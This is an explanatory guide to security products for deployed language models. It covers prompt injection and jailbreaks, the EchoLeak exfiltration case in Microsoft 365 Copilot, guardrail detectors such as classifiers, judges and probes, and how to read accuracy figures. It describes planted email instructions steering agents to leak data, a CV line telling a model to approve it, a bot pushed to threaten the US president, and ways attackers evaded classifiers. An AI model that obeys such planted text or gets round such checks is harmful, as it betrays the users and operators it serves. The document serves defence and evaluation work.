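# Security tools for deployed language models: guardrails against prompt injection and jailbreaks, red-teaming products, and how buyers can judge them

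## What are prompt injection and jailbreaks, and what do security products do about them?

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece (a token) at a time. Companies build these models into customer-service chats, search tools, coding tools and assistants that read a user's email. Many of these products are agents, which are language models that use tools to do things such as send email or edit files. Most attacks on these products consist of text. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce something its developer or operator has forbidden.

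Companies that deploy models buy two kinds of product against these attacks. A guardrail is a component outside the model's training that inspects inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and vendors sell it both as software and as a service. A product can score well on a sound test and still fail against an attacker who adapts the attack to get past it, partly because of how applications feed text to models.

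### One stream of text

Before an assistant answers a question about an employee's mail, the application assembles the model's input. It starts with the operator's instructions, which set out what the assistant is for and what it must refuse. It then adds the employee's message and any outside material the task needs, such as an email, a web page or a database search result. Microsoft (2025) explains that the application joins the outside text to the user's prompt, so the model receives everything as one long sequence.

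Developers use tags to mark which text comes from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to give some of these sources more authority than others. But the tags sit in the same sequence as the text they label, and models follow them less reliably than their designers intended. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured models' internal states and found that text written like a user's message still registered mostly as user text when the tags marked it as tool output.

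The operator also can't just tell the model to disregard outside material, because a summary of an email has to depend on the email. As Microsoft points out, any text in the input is there to influence the output. These models are useful because they can follow instructions in plain language, but here the application needs the model to use the email's content without following instructions in it.

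### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older flaw in programs that use the language SQL to query databases. If a program carelessly pastes a visitor's input into a string of SQL code, a visitor can type code where the form expects a name and make the database run it. In September 2022, the software developer Simon Willison noticed that people were building applications on OpenAI's GPT-3 by joining strings in the same way, and he proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He later credited someone else with coining it in a post of 13 May that year. Preamble had privately reported the flaw itself to OpenAI on 3 May, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

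SQL injection has a proper fix, the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database code containing a placeholder, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value to go there. The database never interprets that value as code. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, with one slot for instructions and others for data, but by April 2023 had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

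In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C acknowledges that the two flaws look alike, because in both an attacker supplies data that the system treats as an instruction. The article gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

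Prompt injection differs from SQL injection in how it can be remedied. A database engine already treats code and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction to enforce. Detecting injections, marking the data and training a model to favour its real instructions are all attempts to add one, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. David C argues this from how the models work and presents it as a strong possibility, not a proven result. Microsoft, which sells defences against the attack, similarly tells organisations in its developer guidance to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

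David C prefers a different old idea, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so its owner can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. The owner should keep the model out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David C advises buyers to beware of sellers who claim their product can "stop" prompt injection, and to look for ones who understand how theirs reduces it.

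David C also draws a worrying parallel between prompt injection and the history of SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after developers had put SQL at the core of many websites without defending them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Developers are now adding language models to most applications at a similar stage of understanding.

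### Who attacks, and who is harmed

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as a user going against the intent of the model's designer, and a prompt injection as a bad actor turning the system away from the intent of its user. Jailbreaks usually aim at content that could harm the public, while prompt injections usually harm particular people by leaking their private data, deleting their files or sending mail in their name.

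That line fits indirect prompt injection better than the direct kind. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions straight into the application, and the operator is normally the one harmed. Willison recorded an early case. In September 2022 a recruitment startup released a GPT-3 Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work. Strangers soon got it to disclose its own instructions, and one got it to threaten the US president. The message that drew the threat was prompt injection because it made the bot drop its task, and on any reasonable reading it was also a jailbreak because it got the bot to make a threat.

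In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, web page or tool result. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They noted that people had previously assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications, in which text planted by one person steered a model that another person was using. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with it, and the victim is the user, who may see nothing unusual.

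How an injection reaches the model does not always indicate whom it harms. Greshake and colleagues describe users who copy text from an attacker's website and paste it into a chat without noticing that it contains instructions. The instructions arrive in the user's own message, as in a direct injection, but the user is the one harmed.

Microsoft treats a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. The severity depends on what the application can access and do. An injected instruction can cause a tool that only summarises web pages to produce a false summary, while an agent that runs commands may run the attacker's commands with the user's permissions.

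### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, privately reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. They named it EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), by Aim Security researcher Itay Ravia, gives the fullest first-hand account. Only an organisation's employees can open its Copilot, but Copilot reads their email, which anyone can send. An outsider could send an employee a single email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, it could follow the instructions and pass confidential data to the sender.

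Ravia calls this a "zero-click" attack because the employee does not have to click on anything. The employee does have to use Copilot now and then, according to the threat model in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and how much they can spend.

Copilot could draw on the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. According to Aim Security's customer FAQ, *EchoLeak*, the attack could leak anything from these sources that was in Copilot's input at the time, along with the conversation so far and details that Microsoft loads in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. That is less than the company's whole archive, but it is, more or less by design, the material most relevant to whatever the employee was working on.

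Microsoft had four defenses in place for Copilot, and the researchers got past all of them. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, a filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule called the content security policy limited the sites from which the page could load images. Copilot also cited its sources, which should have pointed the employee to the strange email. Ravia attributes the classifier's failure partly to training data, since realistic examples of prompt injection are scarce and real ones can take almost any topic, tone or language. The link filter and the browser rule were fixed rules, which can guarantee that a particular attack will fail, but the researchers found routes that these rules did not cover.

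Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from external mail, and that the patches reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim also mentions, on its page for customers, a setting that makes Copilot ignore external email. The options added by the patches may explain why the discoverers' accounts differ.

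Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The US standards institute NIST scored it at 7.5, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. EchoLeak therefore shows what researchers could do to a live, defended product, but it is not evidence of how often criminals do the same. Aim also had a commercial interest, since its page for customers ends by recommending its own guardrail against this class of attack.

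From July 2026, Microsoft's mail-security product also looks for prompt injection in email before the message reaches the mailbox, where an assistant could read it. The check is on by default for customers with Plan 2 or E5 licences (Microsoft, 2026). The product treats a message it identifies as an injection like high-confidence phishing and quarantines it (Office 365 IT Pros, *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections*, 2026).

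### What the two kinds of product do

A mail filter of that sort is a guardrail, though most guardrails sit closer to the model. In its documentation for Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, Microsoft describes a guardrail as a set of controls. Each control specifies a risk, the points at which to scan for it and what to do when it is found. Microsoft lists "user prompt attacks" and "indirect attacks" as separate risks. The detector is the part of a guardrail that scores something as attack or benign, and Foundry's detectors are trained models. Developers can set the open-source guardrails in Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* to respond by blocking, redacting part of the text, making the model try again, or holding a tool call until a person approves it.

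Red-teaming products test a system for weaknesses, mainly before launch, but don't block attacks. The software, or a hired team, sends the system many attacks, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides which succeeded. The customer gets a list of weaknesses to repair and usually a success rate for the attacks. Microsoft reports that the consultancy Accenture is testing one such product, Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, to simulate attacks at scale on entire multi-agent workflows before they go live. People also do this work. More than 800 took part in Microsoft's public contest to attack its defences against prompt injection.

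Suppose an employee asks an agent to read the week's emails from suppliers and enter the delivery dates in the team calendar, and one of the emails comes from an attacker. A guardrail can act at four points. The first is the employee's request, which it checks for jailbreaks and direct injection, finding none here. The second is the model's proposed tool call, a mailbox search, which the guardrail can check before it runs. The third is the tool's response, which contains the emails. This is the guardrail's first chance to see the attacker's text, and if the detector misses it, the text enters the model's context with everything else.

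Suppose that happens, and the model next proposes to forward a contract to an address outside the company. The guardrail checks this request too, because it is another tool call. Even if it doesn't recognise the email as an attack, it only has to detect that nobody asked to send a contract outside the company, and it could hold the message for the employee to approve. The fourth point is the agent's final answer, which the guardrail can search for confidential data or suspicious links.

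A red-teaming product would have tested this scenario earlier, simulating the employee in some tests and the supplier in others, then checking what the agent did with the mail and the calendar.

A guardrail does not necessarily run all four checks. In Foundry, the two tool checks are still in preview and work only if someone has configured them. A guardrail assigned to an agent also completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If a team gives its agent a guardrail that covers only the user's input and the final output, the software will scan the employee's harmless request and the agent's closing message, but not the supplier's email.

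## How does a guardrail decide that something is an attack?

Suppose the company whose agent reads suppliers' emails turns on scanning of tool results, so that a detector checks each email before the agent reads it. Most detectors give the text a score and treat it as an attack if the score is above a threshold, which the vendor or the customer sets. Detectors produce the score in different ways, which affects how long a check takes, which attacks the detector can recognise and who can run it.

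### Small text classifiers

Some detectors are small language models trained only to classify text as an attack or benign. One open example, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Meta also offers a version with 22 million. The models they protect usually have billions.

The application gives the classifier up to 512 tokens, which is less than a page of English. The classifier processes them in one pass and returns a label, "benign" or "malicious", with a probability. It is fast because it doesn't generate text. Meta measured 92 milliseconds for the larger model and 19 for the smaller one on an A100, a graphics chip used in data centres.

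Meta trained both models on ordinary web text and user prompts, along with known injections and jailbreaks, synthetic attacks, and material from red teaming the previous version. Text counts as an attack if it explicitly tries to override the protected model's existing instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to succeed. A request for something dangerous is therefore benign if it doesn't try to override those instructions.

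This explains two poor scores that *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports for Prompt Guard 2. On two collections of harmful and harmless prompts, the model scored 8.5 and 41 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to recognise harmful content, scored about 77 on both. A buyer who wants to stop dangerous answers as well as override attempts may need both kinds of model.

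The first version, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, used a broader definition. It had a "jailbreak" label for explicit violations and an "injection" label for prompt-like text in general. Meta advised developers to apply only the jailbreak label to users' messages, because users need freedom to phrase their requests. It recommended both labels for third-party content, since an email or web page shouldn't normally contain anything like a prompt, and an injection there can harm the user. Meta dropped the injection label from version 2 after finding it too broad to be useful. An email that politely asks an assistant to forward a contract, without telling it to disregard anything, may therefore no longer count as an attack.

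The security company Protect AI offers a detector of the same kind. Meta compared it with Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, with each detector set so that it reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81% of attacks and Protect AI's detector prevented 22%. Because Meta makes Prompt Guard 2, this is weak evidence about which product is better. Meta also warns that attackers may design text to get past Prompt Guard 2. It recommends that customers train the model further on their own data, because normal text varies so much between applications.

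Published delays can differ enormously. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, recorded 10.28 seconds for Prompt Guard, more than a hundred times Meta's figure. They used a different graphics card, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the two teams probably ran or timed the model differently. Lasso Security's own benchmarks show its engine LEAP taking under five milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor, according to *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, Agent Security Index's directory of 17 products. Buyers can only find out how much delay a product will add by timing it inside their own application.

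### Long documents

A contract of 20,000 tokens is about 40 times longer than Prompt Guard can scan at once. Meta recommends splitting such texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. With enough hardware, the user waits little longer than for one segment, but the company pays to scan all 40.

Splitting a document into segments creates two problems. A cut can fall in the middle of an injected instruction and leave each half looking harmless. Developers can reduce this risk by letting the segments overlap, but then the classifier has to scan more of them. False alarms also add up, because a single flagged segment is enough to flag the document. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of benign segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag about a third of benign 40-segment contracts (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). Real errors aren't fully independent, so the true share may be lower, but a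 threshold that works for chat messages can still be far too sensitive for contracts.

### Language models as judges

A guardrail can also use a larger language model to decide whether text is an attack. The application sends the model a description of what counts as an attack, along with the text to check, and reads its output. The customer can change the policy by editing the description. Some developers fine-tune a model for the task, as Meta did with Llama Guard, which outputs "safe" or "unsafe".

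Reasoning guards write out an argument before they label a prompt. Islam and colleagues built one called ARBITER from a model with 8 billion parameters. It writes a short case that the prompt is harmless and another that it is harmful, compares them, and then gives a label. If the label is "unsafe", ARBITER also lists the words in the prompt that led to that label.

Each word of reasoning that a guard generates adds delay. On one H100 graphics chip, ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 seconds for a guard without reasoning. Islam and colleagues cite earlier work in which unrestricted reasoning added 171% to the delay, while reasoning limited to one sentence added 35%.

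A guardrail's written argument may be less useful to an auditor than it looks, because it doesn't always match the decision. Two annotators read 200 of ARBITER's arguments and found that the verdict in the comparison matched the final label in only about 85% of them.

SelfGrader, the detector built by Zhang and colleagues, has a model grade each prompt from 0 to 100. It uses the probability that the model gives to each possible grade to calculate an average from the likeliest ones, rather than relying on a written verdict. It does this once for how malicious the prompt is and once for how benign, then combines the results. Without the benign score, the share of benign prompts that SelfGrader blocked rose from 1.9% to 29%. The full method took 0.77 seconds per prompt.

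Any judge of this kind receives the attacker's text in the same stream as its own instructions, so an attacker can try prompt injection on the judge as well as on the model it protects.

### Probes on the protected model

A probe uses the protected model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. These numbers carry information about the text so far. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text is an attack. Developers train it by finding weights that separate labelled attacks from labelled benign text.

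A probe adds almost no delay because it reads activations the model already computes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

The guardrail still has to combine the scores for thousands of tokens into one decision. Averaging all the scores can hide a short harmful passage in a long document, but the highest single score can be a fluke. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on averages over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token doesn't get a whole answer flagged.

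In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes built at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the team changed how the probe combined its scores. One successful design added up the highest score from each of several sets of weights. The team only partly solved the problems of jailbreaks and conversations with several turns.

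Each new model needs its own probe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that probes for larger models needed far fewer labelled examples. On a task of telling true statements from false ones, the probe for a model with half a billion parameters needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to the best performance it could reach, while the probe for a model with 72 billion parameters needed 240.

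Wu and Wei also tested probes on prompt injection. Every example hides a request in an email, web page or other material, and the labels record whether that request is harmful. A probe trained on these labels may learn to detect harmful requests rather than injected ones. It could miss an injected request to forward a contract, because forwarding a contract is harmless in itself.

Customers who use a model through its developer's API normally can't see the model's activations, so they depend on the developer to run the probes. A company that hosts an open-weight model can train its own probes.

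Anthropic and Google both combine probes with language models. In Anthropic's system, a probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides the outcome. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The probe can flag far more exchanges than a detector that blocks people directly, because its flags only trigger a second check.

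Kramár and colleagues instead use two thresholds. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model handles the cases in between. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while running the language model on fewer than 10% of prompts. Anthropic's tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's covered cyberattacks. Neither set of tests included indirect prompt injection.

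### Tests that expose an injection by its effect

An injection has to change what a model does, and some detectors look for that change. In known-answer detection, the detector generates a random secret string. It instructs a separate language model to repeat the string and ignore the text that follows, then adds the supplier's email. If the model repeats the string, the detector treats the email as clean. If the string is missing, the detector treats the email as an attack, on the assumption that the model followed something in it instead. An attacker can't simply tell the model to print the string, because they don't know it.

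The test works best with a model that readily follows injected instructions. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains its model to be more vulnerable to injection than an ordinary one. The training alternates between optimising attacks to leave the secret intact and training the model to fail on those attacks. DataSentinel missed at most 7% of existing attacks and raised almost no false alarms. Known-answer detection with an ordinary model missed up to 21% of attacks generated by optimisation and wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts on one task.

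DataSentinel works less well when the attacker wants the model to perform the user's task but give a different result. If an application asks a model whether a post is spam, a spammer can write a post that leads the model to answer "not spam". The post contains no competing instruction, so nothing distracts the detection model from repeating its secret. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) identifies a structural weakness in known-answer detection that is hard to fix with further training. Each check also requires an extra call to a language model.

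*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends much more on the attacker's text than on the user's request. At every step, MELON runs the model a second time with the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools. It then compares the tool calls from the two runs.

When the agent's job is to copy delivery dates into a calendar, the model in the second run sees the suppliers' emails but not the employee's request, so it has no reason to forward a contract. If it proposes to forward one in both runs, the instruction probably came from an email. The second run may reach the attacker's task sooner because it has no other work to do, so MELON stores that run's tool calls and compares them with later steps of the real run.

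On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON combined with a defensive prompt reduced attack success to 0.32%, and the agent still completed about 69% of users' tasks. The second run roughly doubles the number of model calls, although the two runs can happen at the same time. MELON compares only tool calls, so it won't detect an injection that merely makes a summary false. It may also raise a false alarm when a user wants the agent to follow instructions in an email, such as a colleague's to-do list.

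### Comparing an action with the user's goal

A guardrail can check whether the agent's next action makes sense for the user instead of judging whether an email looks malicious. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a guardrail that uses a language model to do this before each tool call and again on the result.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent proposes to call a weather function. The guardrail returns a record containing the question ("user_goal"), the proposed call ("action") and a description of what the agent is doing ("observation"). The record also gives the judge's confidence that the action does not fit the goal ("confidence"), which is 0.1. This is below the "threshold" of 0.7, so "flagged" is false. If the agent also tries to wire money to an unknown recipient, the guardrail flags that call because it has nothing to do with the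 weather.

The check on results works similarly. If the weather tool also returned the user's bank balance, the guardrail would flag the balance as unrelated private data. The guardrail isn't meant to flag clumsy but reasonable actions, incomplete answers or refusals.

With the default model, GPT-4.1-mini, half of the checks finished within 1.48 seconds and 95% within 2.56. An agent that makes five tool calls needs ten checks, which take about 15 seconds at the median speed if they run one after another. GPT-5 took about four seconds per check.

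This approach would probably catch the forwarded contract, even if the email asked for it politely. It is less likely to help when the attacker's action resembles the user's. If an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice and an injected instruction changes the account number, the agent is still making a payment, as the employee requested. Vague requests such as "deal with my inbox" also give the judge little to compare the agent's actions with.

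*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a related check in Meta's open-source framework. The check inspects the agent's written reasoning for signs that someone has changed its goal. Meta uses the framework, which also includes Prompt Guard 2, in production, but the paper called the reasoning check experimental.

### What to scan, and when

Where a company places a detector matters as much as how it works. Most guardrail models are trained on an agent's inputs and outputs, not on the data that moves between its components, according to *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a tool that acts later, intercepting tool calls, file operations and shell commands before they reach the computer. A filter on the model's text can't directly control those actions.

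Placement also affects how much delay the user notices. An application can start generating an answer while it checks the prompt, and discard the answer if the check fails. It can't discard an email or a bank transfer that has already been sent, so it has to finish checking an action before running it.

Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another that saw only answers. Attackers got past the first by scattering pieces of a request through harmless material, and past the second by having the model reply in substitute terms that looked innocent without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt, then checks the answer alongside it as the model writes. Human red teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the new classifier needed 50% more computing power. The cascade with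 a probe later removed most of that extra computation.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an output check adds to an input check. The input check compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks, then looks for strategies described in research papers. If the prompt passes, the protected model answers, and the output check compares that answer with example answers to successful jailbreaks.

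GuardrailAgent's input check alone detected 93.1% of jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, and adding the output check raised this to 93.9%. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of benign prompts. The output check added about two percentage points with two other protected models.

These gains are small partly because many jailbreak prompts never produced a harmful answer for the output check to find. Chang and colleagues therefore ran a second test using only prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from ChatGLM3-6B. The input check missed 13.7% of these. The output check caught only 15.9% of the misses, which raised total detection from about 86% to 88.5%.

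The output check was more valuable as a source of new examples. When it catches a jailbreak, GuardrailAgent can add the prompt to the store of examples that the input check uses. When that store started empty, the input check's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 jailbreak prompts. This worked best on attacks that reuse a template, and much less well on attacks in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, since each prompt looks different.

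GuardrailAgent is slow, mostly because it calls an outside model. Its input check took 6.8 seconds on average and its output check 3.6. Chang and colleagues tested it on older models with weak safety training to make its effect easier to see, so their results don't show how much protection it would add to a current model. The tests covered jailbreaks, not injections hidden in emails or web pages.

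### After a flag

The simplest response is to block the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the protected model never sees it and the user receives a fixed message. This suits a chat, where a wrongly blocked user can rephrase.

Zhu and colleagues point out that adding a detection model reduces the useful work an agent completes while under attack. If one flagged email stops the whole task, anyone who can send an email can stop the agent. The application could instead remove the suspicious email and continue with the others, but it should at least tell the employee what it left out. Otherwise, a false alarm would leave a delivery date out of the calendar without anyone noticing.

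Human approval makes more sense for rare and serious actions, such as sending a contract outside the company, because people who have to approve every tool call will probably stop reading the requests.

A guardrail can also just log what it finds. Meta suggests using Prompt Guard to identify repeat attackers and patterns of misuse. Anthropic's December test was a "shadow deployment", in which the new system scored real traffic without affecting what users received. A buyer can do the same before turning on blocking to find out how often a product would interrupt ordinary work.

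### What the commercial products cover

The table's descriptions of the commercial products come from Agent Security Index, which checked its entries against vendors' sites, code repositories or other public sources and last updated its list on 20 November 2026. The table also uses what Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI disclose about their detectors.

| Product | What it screens | Attacks listed | Type of detector |
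|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | User prompts and documents; tool responses for some agents, in preview | Direct attacks, including jailbreaks, and indirect injection | Trained models |
| Google Model Armor | Prompts, responses and agent interactions | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Not in the directory |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Content sent to Bedrock models, or to others through an API | "Prompt attacks", with no breakdown | Not in the directory |
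| Lakera Guard, now Check Point AI Guardrails | Prompts, outputs, tool calls, tool responses and tool descriptions | "Prompt attacks", with no breakdown | Not in the directory |
| Cloudflare AI Security for Apps | Traffic to AI applications, at the edge of Cloudflare's network | Prompt injection | Not in the directory |
| F5 AI Guardrails | Models and agents, including actions and tool use | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Not in the directory |
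| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Any text, in segments of up to 512 tokens | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Small text classifier |
| OpenAI Guardrails, injection check | Tool calls and their results | Mainly indirect injection | Language model comparing actions with the user's goal |

Lakera's entry lists tool responses, which is where the supplier's email would arrive. The entries for Google, Amazon, Cloudflare and F5 don't specify whether "prompt injection" or "prompt attacks" includes instructions planted in outside material. A buyer should ask, and check which settings turn that protection on.

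The directory describes what most of the commercial products screen but not how they detect attacks, though the vendors may publish more elsewhere. For example, F5 lets customers write policies in ordinary language, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that a language model reads them. A buyer who knows the type of detector can predict some of its weaknesses, such as a small classifier's trouble with long contracts or a judge's exposure to the attacker's text.

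Open tools are easier to inspect, but their maintainers may stop updating them. The developers of LLM Guard, a set of scanners for inputs and outputs, archived the project on 9 July 2026. Vigil, another open scanner, last received new code in January 2024.

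## What does a detection accuracy figure mean?

Check Point (2025) claimed detection rates above 98% and false positives below 0.5% for the guardrail Lakera Guard when it announced that it was buying the product's maker, Lakera. It didn't name the test, the threshold or the share of test items that were attacks. ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* repeated the figures as results that the product "has been shown to deliver". Even if both figures are accurate, about 98 of every 100 alerts could be false if only one in 10,000 of a customer's inputs is an attack.

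### Four counts

Suppose a vendor tests a detector on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign items, and it performs exactly at the limits that Check Point gave.

| | Attacks | Benign items |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 980 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 995 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, 5 out of 1,000, or 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, 980 out of 985, or 99.5%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 98.7%.

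Recall and the false positive rate each use one column of the table, so the ratio of attacks to benign items in the test doesn't affect them, but it does affect precision and F1, which use both columns. None of the four measures what a missed attack did, which the attack success rate in red-teaming reports is meant to measure.

### Moving the threshold

Raising a detector's threshold makes it flag fewer benign items, but also fewer attacks. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects for the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, using about 24,000 prompts.

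| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

Each row shows the same detector at a different operating point. Meta had reported 71% recall at a 1% false positive rate on its own test data, and detectors often do worse on unfamiliar data.

The threshold means little to a buyer without the two rates it produces. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one detector five times, changing only the random seed. The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the five versions performed similarly.

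Some detectors lose nearly all their recall when the threshold goes up. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested the PIGuard detector on tool results from AgentDojo. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the results that contained injections, but it also flagged a fifth of the clean ones. At a threshold that kept false positives to 1%, it caught only 2.1% of the results that contained injections.

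A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the whole trade-off by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) reduces it to one number, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every attack above every benign item has an AUC of 1.

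Most of that area comes from thresholds no company would use, because nine tenths of the graph's width lies above a false positive rate of 10%. In tests by Jacob and colleagues, Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than its rival InjecGuard (0.874 versus 0.765). But at a false positive rate of 1%, InjecGuard caught more attacks (20.4% versus 12.8%). At 0.1%, Prompt Guard again caught more (9.4% versus 6.6%).

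A detector with an almost perfect AUC can still miss many attacks. The best detector that Jacob and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.998. It caught 94.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. The team later regretted using the test data to choose the thresholds for these rates, because a customer has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic.

### When attacks are rare

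Half the items in the first table were attacks. The share of requests that are attacks, called the base rate, is probably far lower in real traffic. If a company receives 1,000,000 requests and its detector again performs at Check Point's limits, the results depend heavily on how many of those requests are attacks.

| Attacks among 1,000,000 requests | Attacks flagged | Benign requests flagged | Precision |
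|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 490,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 4,950 | about 66% |
| 100 | 98 | about 5,000 | about 2% |

The detector is equally good in every row. With 100 attacks, it still misses only two, but someone who reviews its alerts will see about 51 false ones for each real one. For a base rate *b*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, the general formula is:

precision = *bR* ÷ (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

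When *b* is very small, better recall hardly changes precision. Catching all 100 attacks would raise precision from 1.92% to 1.96%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 9%. Lakera (2025) claims false positive rates "as low as 0.1-0.2%" after tuning its models to each customer's data. These are its best results, so a new customer shouldn't expect them on the first day.

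Vendors and researchers rarely test at low base rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of hijacking in records of an agent's tool calls. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

Abbasi and colleagues then built a detector with an AUC of 0.879 and calculated that, if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. Its precision would therefore be 11.7% if a company's benign sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard to tell from attacks.

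A stronger language model can improve precision, at least on some data. Abbasi and colleagues ran LlamaFirewall's prompt for checking whether an agent is pursuing someone else's goal on recorded AgentDojo sessions. With Llama 3.3 70B, the check flagged 17.3% of benign sessions, which gives a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8%, and precision rose to 32%. On a second collection of sessions, however, precision with Claude was only 5.4%, slightly lower than with Llama.

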